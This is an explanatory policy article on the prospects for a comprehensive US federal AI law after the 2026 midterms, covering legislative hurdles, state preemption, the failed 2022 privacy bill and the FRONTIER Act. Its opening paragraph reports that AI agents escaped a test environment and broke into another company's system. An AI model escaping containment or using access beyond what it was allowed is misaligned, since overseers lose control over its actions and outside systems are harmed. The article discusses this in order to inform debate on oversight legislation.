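# Can the US Congress pass a comprehensive AI law?

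## How a bill becomes law and the case that an AI bill will not

The United States has no comprehensive artificial intelligence (AI) law, meaning a single federal statute that sets duties for AI developers across many uses. Federal agencies work from older laws and voluntary standards, the states write their own rules, and Congress has legislated on particular harms and on research. Pressure for broader legislation grew quickly in 2026. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, escaped a test environment and got into a system at Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models, as Giella reported in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (2026). In September, current and former employees of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic warned publicly that their own products might threaten human existence. In November, voters gave Democrats control of both chambers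 of Congress from January 2027.

Many people who follow technology law expected no broad AI statute. Jonathan Tam, a partner at the law firm Baker McKenzie, told the news site Tech Brew in October 2025 that the country was "pretty much stuck with a patchwork state approach for the short to midterm future". The site's article, *Will US AI regulation follow the same path as data privacy?*, found nobody particularly hopeful about a big federal AI bill. *Back to the Future, Part II*, a 2025 article from the law firm Constangy, predicted that Congress would pass only narrow or sector-specific laws. Some senators are nearly as pessimistic about their own chamber. "The Senate moves like a glacier," Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, said in November 2026, though he was then running for majority leader and had a reason to criticize it.

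The best argument that a broad AI bill will fail is that it has to get one text past committees, party leaders, 60 senators and a president, and opponents can stop it at any of these points. This holds even if lawmakers are diligent and well informed. A broader bill is harder to pass because each added duty gives another industry, state or faction a reason to object. Congress has also tried and failed for years to pass a general privacy law, which looks like an easier task. One such bill died in 2022, and Constangy, reviewing five years of these bills, concluded that every one "withered on the vine". President Donald Trump has also called the fear of AI taking over the world a hoax.

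Congress could still pass such a law, since no rule prevents it. The argument that it will not is a serious forecast, but its accuracy depends on what counts as a law.

### Three meanings of "act on AI"

A narrow law deals with a single harm or agency. For example, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 covers intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. A comprehensive law covers many uses of AI and puts duties on developers. A licensing regime goes further by requiring developers to get government permission before building or releasing certain AI models, much as a drug company needs approval before selling a new drug.

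Congress could act on AI without ever passing a comprehensive law, though people often confuse the two. It might also refuse to license AI models but still require their developers to test them and report accidents, and hold them liable for damage.

Most of the proposals in circulation at the end of 2026 fall short of a licence. An evaluation becomes a licence only if the government can block a release because of the result. In a letter of 19 November, Senator Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked the next majority leader to have a "day-one plan" for AI, with outside evaluation of AI systems and clear rules for holding companies accountable (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He also wanted the Senate to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors without human control. Van Hollen's plan would make independent evaluation mandatory, according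 to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026).

### Where a bill can die

After a member introduces a bill, it goes to one or more committees. The chair decides whether to hold a markup, the meeting at which members amend the bill and vote on sending it to the full chamber. Most bills on any subject never get a markup. Committee review is harder for an AI bill because, as Van Hollen pointed out, AI touches every standing committee in the Senate, and a chair with a claim to part of a bill can hold it up.

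A bill that clears committee still needs floor time, which the Speaker controls in the House and the majority leader controls in the Senate. In September 2026, for example, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, pressed for a vote on their bill to create a federal program for assessing AI systems. House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, to delay the recess until AI safeguards had passed, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Johnson had signalled that the House would not act on AI before the six-week recess, as Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). House members can bypass the Speaker with a discharge petition, but it needs 218 signatures, and majority members who sign one defy their own leadership.

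Because of the filibuster, most bills in the Senate need 60 of 100 votes to end debate and reach a final vote. One exception is reconciliation, a process that lets budget bills pass with a simple majority. Its rules exclude provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, which would probably rule out most duties on AI developers.

Both chambers must then pass identical text. They can appoint a conference committee to write a compromise or send amendments back and forth, and both must approve the result. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. If he does neither while Congress is in session, the bill becomes law without his signature. If he does neither and Congress has adjourned in a way that prevents him from returning the bill, it dies.

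A Congress lasts two years, and its unfinished bills lapse when it ends. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill will expire on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first. So will the Frontier Act, a comprehensive AI bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The sponsors of both bills would then have to reintroduce them and start over in committee.

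A bill faces five hurdles (committee, scheduling, the 60 Senate votes, agreement between the chambers, signature), and clearing one often makes it easier to clear others, so multiplying the separate odds understates its chance of becoming law. If a bill had a 70 percent chance at each hurdle and the hurdles were independent, it would become law about 17 percent of the time. But a bill with the majority leader behind it will usually get its markup and its floor time, and one that 60 senators support has probably settled much of what the House would fight over. Sponsors can also avoid needing floor time of their own by attaching their text to a must-pass bill, one that Congress passes nearly every year, such as the defense authorization act.

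### Preemption and the right to sue

Whether a technology bill can get 60 votes depends heavily on two drafting questions. One is how far it should preempt, or override, state law. Congress can set a federal floor, a minimum standard that states may exceed, or a federal ceiling, which prevents states from being stricter. Companies that face many different state laws want a ceiling. Tyler Thompson of the law firm Reed Smith told Tech Brew that he expected there to eventually be 50 slightly different state privacy laws, which would be complicated for any business. Privacy advocates want a floor because they fear that a weak federal law would wipe out stronger existing state protections.

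The other question is who enforces the law. A private right of action lets an individual sue a company for breaking it, without waiting for a regulator. Most state privacy laws lack one and leave enforcement to the state attorney general. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, told Tech Brew that attorneys general's offices generally lack the resources, and that big companies treat the small risk of a case as a cost of doing business. Companies tend to think that allowing private suits invites endless litigation.

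A sponsor cannot settle either question just by making concessions. A federal ceiling on state rules may win Republicans but lose Democrats from states with strong laws of their own, while a right to sue tends to do the opposite. Constangy expected preemption and the choice of enforcement agency to hinder a federal AI law, as happened with privacy bills.

### The votes from January 2027

Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, including two held by senators who caucus with the party but don't belong to it, according to the Associated Press count cited in *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip* (Hanson, 2026). The Republican incumbent in Alaska conceded in late November after the state certified the result (Hanson, *Dan Sullivan Concedes Alaska Senate Race While Citing Election Probes*, 2026).

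Democrats had at least 259 of the 435 House seats on 2 December, with three races undecided, according to Skinner's *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats* (2026). Minnesota was recounting a district where the Democrat led by 324 votes, and two Louisiana districts had runoffs scheduled for 12 December. A majority of 258 seats was already the party's largest since 1992, according to PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026).

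| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |

If Democrats win all three open races, the last figure falls to 28. The override figures assume full attendance, because the Constitution requires two-thirds of the members voting. Ending debate takes 60 votes regardless of absences, because the threshold is three-fifths of the whole Senate.

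The table also assumes that every Democrat votes the same way, which is optimistic. Touchberry (2026) writes in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* that lawmakers are "all over the map" on AI, even within their own parties. Many of the new Democratic senators are moderates from Republican-leaning states such as Kansas and Texas, according to MPR News' *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). Each Democrat who defects means the bill needs one more Republican vote.

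Four Republicans is still not many. Hawley has a bill of his own, and John Kennedy of Louisiana introduced the AI Emergency Button Act, which would have required developers to build in a way for humans to shut their systems down. Sponsoring these bills doesn't commit either senator to a broad Democratic one, and the Senate blocked Kennedy's in September. But the leaders who decide what reaches the floor are changing. Senate Democrats chose Chuck Schumer of New York as majority leader on 1 December, and Hakeem Jeffries, also of New York, is the incoming Speaker. Schumer's spokesperson told Newsweek in November that Senate Democrats were working on "comprehensive legislation" and would make AI a top priority. That promise doesn't guarantee a law, but the obstacle in September, a Speaker unwilling to hold a vote, should be gone.

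Eleven Republican votes would be much harder to win. Eleven is a quarter of the party's 44 senators, and all of them would have to vote against a president of their own party. Democrats could abolish the filibuster for legislation by majority vote and would then no longer need four Republicans to pass an AI bill, but they would still need eleven to override a veto. The bill's chances therefore depend heavily on what Trump would sign.

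### The president's position

On 13 September 2026 Trump acknowledged the need for some regulation but gave no specifics, and said he worried about losing America's edge over China, according to ABC13 Houston's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He was harsher the next day in a post on Truth Social, his social media platform. He used the word "HOAX", wrote that strong regulation would drive AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy", and claimed that the industry was already regulated and that the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026).

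Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump changed his approach, saying that he and a group of AI company leaders had signed an accord that included internal and external reviews of the technology, according to Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord could help either side. Supporters of a law can say that the signatories have conceded the value of outside review, which several of the bills would require, while the White House can argue that a law is now unnecessary.

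On 2 November, the day before the elections, Trump said that he would "become Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost Congress. *Trump says he'll become ‘Mr. Veto’ if Democrats win midterms* (Sanders, 2026) also quotes his prediction that after a month or two of vetoes Democrats would "come over, and you make a deal". He was threatening to veto everything Democrats might send him and did not single out AI. His tone towards Schumer has also varied. In late November he wrote that working with Schumer would be "very hard", and on 1 December he said that Schumer "deserves it", according to ABC News' *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen* (2026).

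Together, these remarks make it likely that the president would veto a strict Democratic bill. They are much weaker evidence of whether he would veto a bill with a federal ceiling that the large AI companies had asked for.

### Past output and a forecast

The record so far favors the view that Congress will not pass a comprehensive AI law. Constangy reported more than 100 AI bills in Congress in 2025 and expected few to become law. Sanders reported that the Congress that convened in January 2025 had passed only 121 laws on all subjects when the Pew Research Center counted them in October 2026, the second fewest of any Congress in four decades.

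Neither number is a good base rate for a comprehensive AI law. Members introduce many bills to make a point, often in near-identical House and Senate versions, so the count of introductions makes failure look more common than it is among bills that someone is seriously trying to pass. The count of laws understates how much Congress enacts, because many measures now pass inside a few very large statutes.

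In *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation*, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked a crowd of forecasters whether a law that substantively regulated AI, or authorized its regulation, would be in place before 1 January 2026. The crowd's final forecast was 1 percent, and the question resolved "No". For a "Yes", both chambers had to pass a bill and the president had to sign it, or Congress had to override his veto. The bill had to name AI explicitly, target AI in particular and create binding requirements, such as mandatory safety standards, prohibited uses or an enforceable compliance mechanism. Executive orders, voluntary guidelines, general privacy laws, research funding and study committees did not count.

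That bar was lower than passing a comprehensive law, because a binding ban on one use of AI could have met it. The "No" is therefore also evidence that no broader law passed in 2025. But it depends on classifying the TAKE IT DOWN Act as a law about published content rather than AI systems, and someone else might have counted that act as meeting the bar.

The 1 percent forecast itself deserves less weight. It was the last one before the question closed, so it mostly reflects how little time a bill had left to pass. One correct forecast is also weak evidence of the forecasters' skill. The deadline fell before the Hugging Face break-in, the September warnings and the change of majority, and the Congress that convenes in January 2027 will have two years to pass a bill.

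## Why the 2022 privacy bill died and whether AI bills face the same dispute

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act came closer to passing than any general privacy bill before it. A House committee approved it 53 to 2 in July 2022, but the full House never voted on it. The immediate reason was a dispute over whether the bill should override California's privacy law. The main AI bills of 2025 and 2026 have faced versions of the same dispute.

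### The deal in the privacy bill

Three committee leaders released a draft of the privacy bill in June 2022: Frank Pallone, the New Jersey Democrat who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee; Cathy McMorris Rodgers of Washington, that committee's senior Republican; and Roger Wicker of Mississippi, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee. Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Senate committee, refused to join them without changes to the draft.

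The bill would have limited companies to the personal data they reasonably needed to provide what a customer had asked for or to serve other purposes listed in the bill. To win support from both parties, the sponsors gave Republicans some of the preemption they wanted in exchange for a limited version of the private right of action Democrats wanted.

The preemption clause would have displaced state laws "covered by" the act. Cameron Kerry, a former acting secretary of commerce, argued in Brookings' *Will California be the death of national privacy legislation?* that this was narrower than it sounded. The Supreme Court has read similar wording to displace state law only where federal law "substantially subsumes" the subject, so states could have kept supplementing the general federal rules. The bill also would have spared general consumer protection laws, civil rights laws and traditional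 privacy lawsuits. The June draft had further exceptions for data breach notices, facial recognition, Illinois's law on biometric data and part of California's privacy law, according to ITIF's *Review of the Proposed “American Data Privacy and Protection Act,” Part 1*. ITIF, a technology policy think tank that wanted full preemption, objected that such a long list defeated the purpose of uniform rules.

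The June draft also limited the right to sue. Individuals could not use it until four years after the act took effect. They then had to notify their state attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and if either agency brought a case, the individual could not. A company that fixed the problem within 45 days could ask the court to dismiss a demand for an injunction. ITIF still expected frivolous suits, reasoning that individuals would be left with the cases no regulator thought worth bringing. Even so, the right went well beyond California's law, which lets people sue only over data breaches. In 2019, Kerry had doubted that businesses would accept any right to sue in a federal bill.

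Three privacy and civil rights advocacy groups compared 25 features of the bill with California's law and judged the bill stronger on 14, roughly equivalent on nine and weaker on two. The count can't settle which law was better overall, because it treats every feature as equally important and the groups were sympathetic to the bill. Still, the comparison makes it hard to argue that the bill would have severely weakened Californians' privacy protections. One of the groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), has since become a leading opponent of the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws.

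### How California stopped it

At the July markup, Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, proposed exempting from preemption any state law that protected consumers more than the bill did. Only Californians voted for her amendment. Jan Schakowsky, an Illinois Democrat and co-sponsor of the bill, called the amendment "a poison pill". Duball reported in *Pelosi opposes proposed American Data Privacy and Protection Act* that two Republicans on the committee, Fred Upton and Billy Long, had warned that they would reconsider their support if the preemption terms changed.

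California kept campaigning after its loss in committee. The state's privacy regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency, voted to oppose the bill and wrote to Speaker Nancy Pelosi on 15 August that it was "a Trojan horse". The agency also told Pelosi that the bill would nearly eliminate its own ability to protect Californians under state law. Kerry replied that the bill expressly let the agency enforce the federal rules instead. The governor, the state attorney general and the speaker of the state assembly also lobbied Pelosi, who represented San Francisco.

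Shortly before the House returned on 6 September, Pelosi announced she would not hold a vote on the bill as written. She said it did not guarantee the same essential protections as California law and that states had to be free to respond to new technology. McMorris Rodgers answered that California "should not be dictating" the rules for everyone else. Pallone promised more talks, but they produced no deal, and the bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2023.

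Kerry thought the bill would probably have passed the House if Pelosi had allowed a vote, and the 53-2 committee vote supports him. Whether it would have become law is much less certain. Cantwell's committee controlled the bill's path in the Senate, and Kirk Nahra, a privacy lawyer at WilmerHale, told Duball that it would face an "uphill struggle" there even if the House passed it. California's campaign explains why the House didn't vote, but Cantwell might have stopped the bill anyway.

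### The case for a floor and the case against

California's privacy regulator wanted the federal bill to set a minimum standard that states could exceed. Some scholars who liked the rest of the bill also preferred this approach, including privacy law professors Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove, who both thought the bill was stronger than California's law.

In TeachPrivacy's *A Faustian Bargain*, Solove gave the bill a B+ but worried about how it would age. He argued that a privacy law passed in 2000 would have included no right to delete data and no special protection for sensitive data, and that Congress would probably never have updated it. Congress passed the main federal law on the privacy of electronic communications in 1986 and has left it badly out of date. States can fill such gaps only if federal law allows them to. Solove also pointed out that HIPAA, the federal health privacy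 law, allows stricter state laws and that no flood of state laws followed.

Kerry thought HIPAA was a poor comparison because it covers one sector, while the 2022 bill covered nearly the whole economy. A floor also requires someone to decide whether the state or federal law is stricter, which gets harder the broader the two laws are. Jessica Rich, who once ran consumer protection at the FTC and had applied such a test to a financial privacy law, told him that floor preemption "can be unmanageable in practice". But Kerry objected to a floor mainly because he expected it to lose the bill its Republican votes and perhaps some Democratic ones.

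Solove was right about the risk that the law would become outdated, and Kerry was probably right about the votes. Solove offered a compromise in which preemption would expire after five to ten years unless Congress renewed it. Nahra similarly suggested preventing states from going further for five or ten years. The sponsors of an AI bill later tried a version with a shorter time limit.

### The privacy bills of 2024 and 2026

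In April 2024 Cantwell and McMorris Rodgers released the American Privacy Rights Act, which again combined preemption with a right to sue. Cantwell's support removed the main Senate obstacle of 2022, but the bill made less progress than the 2022 bill. Civil rights groups turned against it after a new draft dropped its protections against discrimination, House Republican leaders objected to it, and in June the committee cancelled its markup. The SECURE Data Act, a privacy bill from 2026, had not become law by early December and will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

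### Blocking state AI laws without replacing them

Congress's first big fight over AI preemption was about a proposal to block state laws without setting any federal AI rules. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate needed only a simple majority to pass the provision as part of a budget bill, but on 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

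That margin exaggerates the opposition. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed the ban in the Senate, voted to remove it once its defeat was clear. The provision also offered opponents no federal protection in return for giving up state laws. The vote is therefore good evidence that the Senate won't accept preemption alone, but weak evidence about a bill that combines preemption with duties on developers.

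*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republican leaders were circulating similar language again by November 2025. That month, Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (quoted in Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). The annual defense bill was the most likely way to enact a ban on state AI laws, but Congress then passed the bill without one.

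On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which required the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the FTC sought comment on a proposed statement that federal regulation would override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law, and EPIC's director, Alan Butler, had made a similar argument about the president, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

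Executive pressure may still change what states do. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on challenges from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported six months after the order that other states had kept regulating. Companies that want one reliable set of rules therefore still need a federal statute, so they have a reason to accept some federal duties. Solove saw the same motive behind industry's support for a privacy law in 2022.

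The White House has asked Congress for that statute. Its March 2026 framework called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would broadly override existing state AI laws and leave oversight to existing agencies, according to Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026).

### The June draft

Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption before he persuaded Trahan, according to LawAI, a research institute on law and AI. In June 2026 they released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which combined safety duties for developers of the most advanced models with three years of preemption, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also have raised the authorized budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the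 government's AI testing body, to $100 million a year. The center's appropriation was $15 million, according to the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

The draft's federal duties closely resembled those in three state laws on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. The preemption clause could have displaced all three laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). States would then have lost laws whose substance the draft mostly kept, and the preemption would have been shorter than Solove had proposed for privacy.

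Many state officials opposed it anyway. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported that 104 Democratic state legislators, 98 Republicans and one independent asked Congress on 16 June to remove the preemption. They argued that a freeze would keep them from responding while AI advanced quickly. The co-chairs of a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. One co-chair, Ted Lieu, is a California Democrat who had led an earlier AI task force with Obernolte.

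### The FRONTIER Act

In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would apply to companies that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its duties grow with the company's size. All these companies would have to publish a report on the capabilities and risks of each new frontier model and tell the Commerce Department about serious safety incidents. Those with revenue above $50 million that have also spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and undergo a yearly audit. The very largest would need continuing assessment by an outside organization. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a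 single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

The bill requires licenses for the outside assessors but not for the models. However, the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development or use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, and renewal would require a new finding.

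The preemption clause is narrower than June's but has no expiry date. According to the text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, it bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: outside auditing, incident reporting and disclosure about catastrophic risks. The auditing category includes any requirement that a developer get approval before training or releasing a model because of catastrophic risk, so a state could not create its own licensing system for such risks. States would keep their general laws, rules for businesses that use AI, protections for minors and control over their own purchases.

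A reader might take the word "new" to spare laws that states have already passed, but the sponsors' summary says the clause is aimed at existing statutes in California, New York and Illinois. If Congress passed this wording, a court might have to decide whether it covers those statutes.

The clause also protects anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, while the federal rules apply only above the computing threshold. The summary describes a Commerce Department power to raise that threshold but mentions none to lower it. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, those models could fall outside the federal rules while states still couldn't require safety disclosures or audits from their makers. Solove's worry about outdated law applies here too, and AI changes much faster than privacy.

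Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill together, and they presented uniformity as a benefit. In the announcement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Trahan praised "a single, clear national standard", and Scott Peters, a California Democrat, welcomed an alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork".

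After the elections Trahan changed her position. On 19 November she published a revised summary calling for "floor preemption", under which states could keep laws more protective than the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast. Eshoo had asked for essentially the same thing in 2022. It should be easier to tell which law is stricter here than in privacy, because the bill covers fewer subjects. A one-day state deadline for reporting an incident would plainly be stricter than a three-day federal deadline. But a state law that required more disclosure would be harder to compare with a federal law that required better audits.

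Senators were considering a different trade in September. Their draft would legally require AI companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm (a "duty of care") and let the government block unsafe models. In return, it would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, citing Reuters). Stronger federal powers might persuade more Democrats to give up state laws, but they would also make the bill harder to reconcile with Trump's warning that strong regulation would bankrupt the industry.

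### Where the privacy comparison holds

State officials oppose preemption in AI bills as they did in the privacy bill, and the opposition now comes from both parties. In 2022 California led the opposition, and its allies in committee were all Californians. Nearly half of the state legislators who signed the June letter were Republicans. They have no vote in Congress, but their signatures make it easier for Republican senators to resist the White House on preemption, as nearly all of those senators did in July 2025.

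The number of states with their own laws matters less than it seems. Five states had passed comprehensive privacy laws by late 2022, and three had passed frontier AI laws by October 2026, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Fewer laws should mean fewer defenders, but California alone was enough to stop a House vote in 2022 because Speaker Pelosi came from there. Schumer and Jeffries, who will control the Senate and House floors from January, both represent New York, and California, New York and Illinois together hold 95 of the 435 House seats. Neither has to defend New York's law as Pelosi defended California's, but people will urge both to do so.

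The dispute over private lawsuits applies less to AI bills. The FRONTIER Act would rely on federal and state attorneys general for enforcement and give the public no general right to sue developers under it. It would also leave general state laws in place, which should allow many ordinary injury claims to continue. The duty of care proposed in the Senate could revive the dispute, because lawmakers would have to decide who may sue a company that breaches it.

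The 2022 privacy bill also had far more support before it failed. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 53 to 2, while LegiScan still listed the *FRONTIER Act* as pending in that committee in September. Axios expected that if Democrats won the House, their AI framework would probably replace the bipartisan text as the main bill. A Democratic framework that set a federal floor for state laws would please many of the people who objected in June, and the new House majority could pass it alone. It would still need at least four Republican votes in the Senate, and Upton and Long had been ready to abandon a bill they supported over the same change.

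## Expertise, staff, committees and lobbying

Even if Congress settled the preemption dispute, it would still have to write the law. Pessimists doubt that it can, arguing that few members understand AI, that congressional staffs are too small to compensate, and that the industry fills the gap with its own experts and money.

A technical law has to specify which models it covers, what a safety test must measure, how soon a company must report an accident, and who can update the rules as the technology changes. Members rarely work out these details themselves. Committee staff negotiate them, nonpartisan attorneys turn them into legal text, and support agencies answer questions.

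### Who writes the bills

House committees employed 1,947 people in 1994 and 1,258 in 1995, after a new Republican majority cut their staffs. In 2023 they employed 1,170. *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023* (Petersen, 2023) takes these counts from House telephone directories. Senate committee staff grew by about 10 percent over roughly the half-century that report covers, according to a Roll Call article reprinted by Tonkawa News.

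A small committee staff can still write a complex bill. The House Energy and Commerce Committee had 92 staff members in 2022, when it approved the long and technical privacy bill. Pelosi objected to the bill's preemption of state law, and a larger staff would not have changed her mind.

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on technology, and closed it in 1995 by ending its funding, which then paid for 143 full-time staff. Giella reported that Van Hollen wants to re-establish the office. Congress never repealed the law that created it, so it could revive the office mainly by restoring the funding. But the old office often took more than a year to finish a major study, and a new one would also have to hire staff, so its studies would probably come too late to shape a bill in 2027.

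The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, now does some of this work. It set up a science and technology team in 2019 and published an assessment of generative AI, with options for policymakers, in 2025. In fiscal year 2025, GAO gave members technical help, including briefings and comments on bills, more than 640 times (Brown, 2026, *Fiscal Year 2027*). About a third of those cases concerned appropriations law.

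GAO is shrinking, however. It had the equivalent of 3,556 full-time staff in fiscal 2025 and 3,353 in 2026, and it planned for 3,210 in 2027 even if Congress granted the budget increase it had requested. In 2025 House Republicans tried and failed to cut its funding nearly in half, ArcaMax reported. GAO's head at the time, Gene Dodaro, had warned that the bill would eliminate at least 2,200 jobs and reverse the buildup of technology expertise that Congress had ordered, according to MeriTalk. In April 2026 a House subcommittee approved a smaller cut, which would have eliminated about 1,000 jobs, according to POGO's *Weakening GAO Harms Taxpayers and Decreases Accountability* (2026). Both proposals also restricted GAO's right to sue the executive branch, so they probably had more to do with a fight over federal spending than with technology.

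The Congressional Research Service explains existing law and compares bills for members, but it doesn't recommend policies. It had 747 employees in 2000, according to the encyclopedia article *Congressional staff*, and has had roughly 600 in recent years.

Congress also hosts experts as fellows. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in congressional offices since 1973, and the TechCongress program has placed technologists there since 2016. These fellows usually stay for about a year, and outside organizations often pay them. In 2023 critics objected that Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about catastrophic AI risks, was funding fellows in offices that worked on AI bills.

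### What members learned in 2023 and 2024

In June 2023 Schumer, then majority leader, argued that AI was so complex and changing so fast that "a new approach is required", according to Good Morning America (2023). He wanted experts to brief senators together in a series of forums while committee chairs began drafting bills with their Republican counterparts. The Senate held nine of these closed-door forums that autumn, with more than 150 participants.

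In May 2024 Schumer and three other senators published a roadmap based on the forums. It called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-defense AI research and development, and left most regulatory questions to the committees. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, complain that technology executives got "extraordinary access" to senators and that the roadmap contained little about guardrails. Hickok and Rotenberg, who work at an AI policy advocacy group, had asked Schumer in 2023 to open the meetings. They think later bills failed partly because the secrecy kept the press and the public from learning enough about the proposals. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from talks on bipartisan legislation.

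Neither the closed meetings nor Republican opposition fully explains why the AI bills failed. The 2022 privacy bill failed despite public hearings and a public markup, so openness might not have saved the AI bills. Schumer needed Republican votes to overcome a filibuster, and Republicans controlled the House, but he controlled the Senate floor and could have forced votes that put their opposition on record. The closed meetings may have affected the roadmap's priorities more than the bills' fate, though this is hard to check because the Senate released no full record of them.

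The House set up an AI task force in 2024 with 12 members from each party, led by Obernolte and Ted Lieu. After studying AI for most of a year, the task force published a report in December with 89 recommendations. It favored working through existing agencies, sector by sector, over passing a single comprehensive law right away.

A few members have technical training. Obernolte has a master's degree in AI and founded a video game company. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, began studying for a master's in machine learning in his seventies. Lieu has an undergraduate degree in computer science (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2023). A handful of trained members can be enough to draft a bill, since most of their colleagues only have to decide whether to support it.

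But Lieu and Obernolte disagree about how much power to leave to the states, which a computer science degree doesn't settle. Lieu rejected Obernolte's June draft and has since backed a different bill that would require a "kill switch" in powerful models.

A lack of expertise in Congress is therefore more likely to make an AI law worse than to stop one from passing. Regulators could apparently raise the FRONTIER Act's computing threshold but not lower it, a flaw that more technical staff might catch. Better-informed members might also take the risks more seriously. Speaker Johnson said in September that companies could "self-police" and that warnings of human extinction were overstated, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). But his main objection to a moratorium was that the United States would lose its edge over China, and a briefing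 on how AI models work might not change his mind about that.

### Leaving the details to an agency

Congress can leave some technical rules to an agency. In 2023 Senator Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, proposed a five-member commission to regulate AI and large digital platforms. He argued that technology was moving "quicker than Congress could ever hope to keep up with", according to Competition Policy International's *Senators Introduce Bill To Form US Regulatory Agency Just For AI*. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Senator Bennet proposes federal commission to regulate artificial intelligence* (2023) explained that his bill would have let the commission write rules for deciding which platforms were important enough to regulate.

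The Supreme Court has since made this approach harder. For 40 years, under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference, judges had generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Court told judges to decide for themselves what a law means. Suppose Congress required developers to guard against "unreasonable risk" and an agency read this as a duty to protect a model's files from theft. Under the old rule, a company that sued would have had to show that the agency's reading was unreasonable, but now it only has to persuade a judge that another reading is better.

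*Loper Bright* still allows Congress to give an agency discretion explicitly. Judges then check whether the agency stayed within its limits and gave good reasons. Congress is therefore much safer directing the commerce secretary to set a computing threshold by rule than leaving the term "frontier model" vague and relying on the agency to define it. In 2025 the Supreme Court also declined to revive an old doctrine that could have sharply limited how much power Congress may give agencies.

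Congress now has to anticipate more disputes when it drafts laws, which takes skilled staff. Both conservative and liberal experts called for more such staff at a House hearing on the end of *Chevron* deference, Roll Call's Jim Saksa reported. Congress must also clearly state when it is giving an agency power over a major policy question. The FRONTIER Act explicitly grants the power to suspend a dangerous model, which should help it in court.

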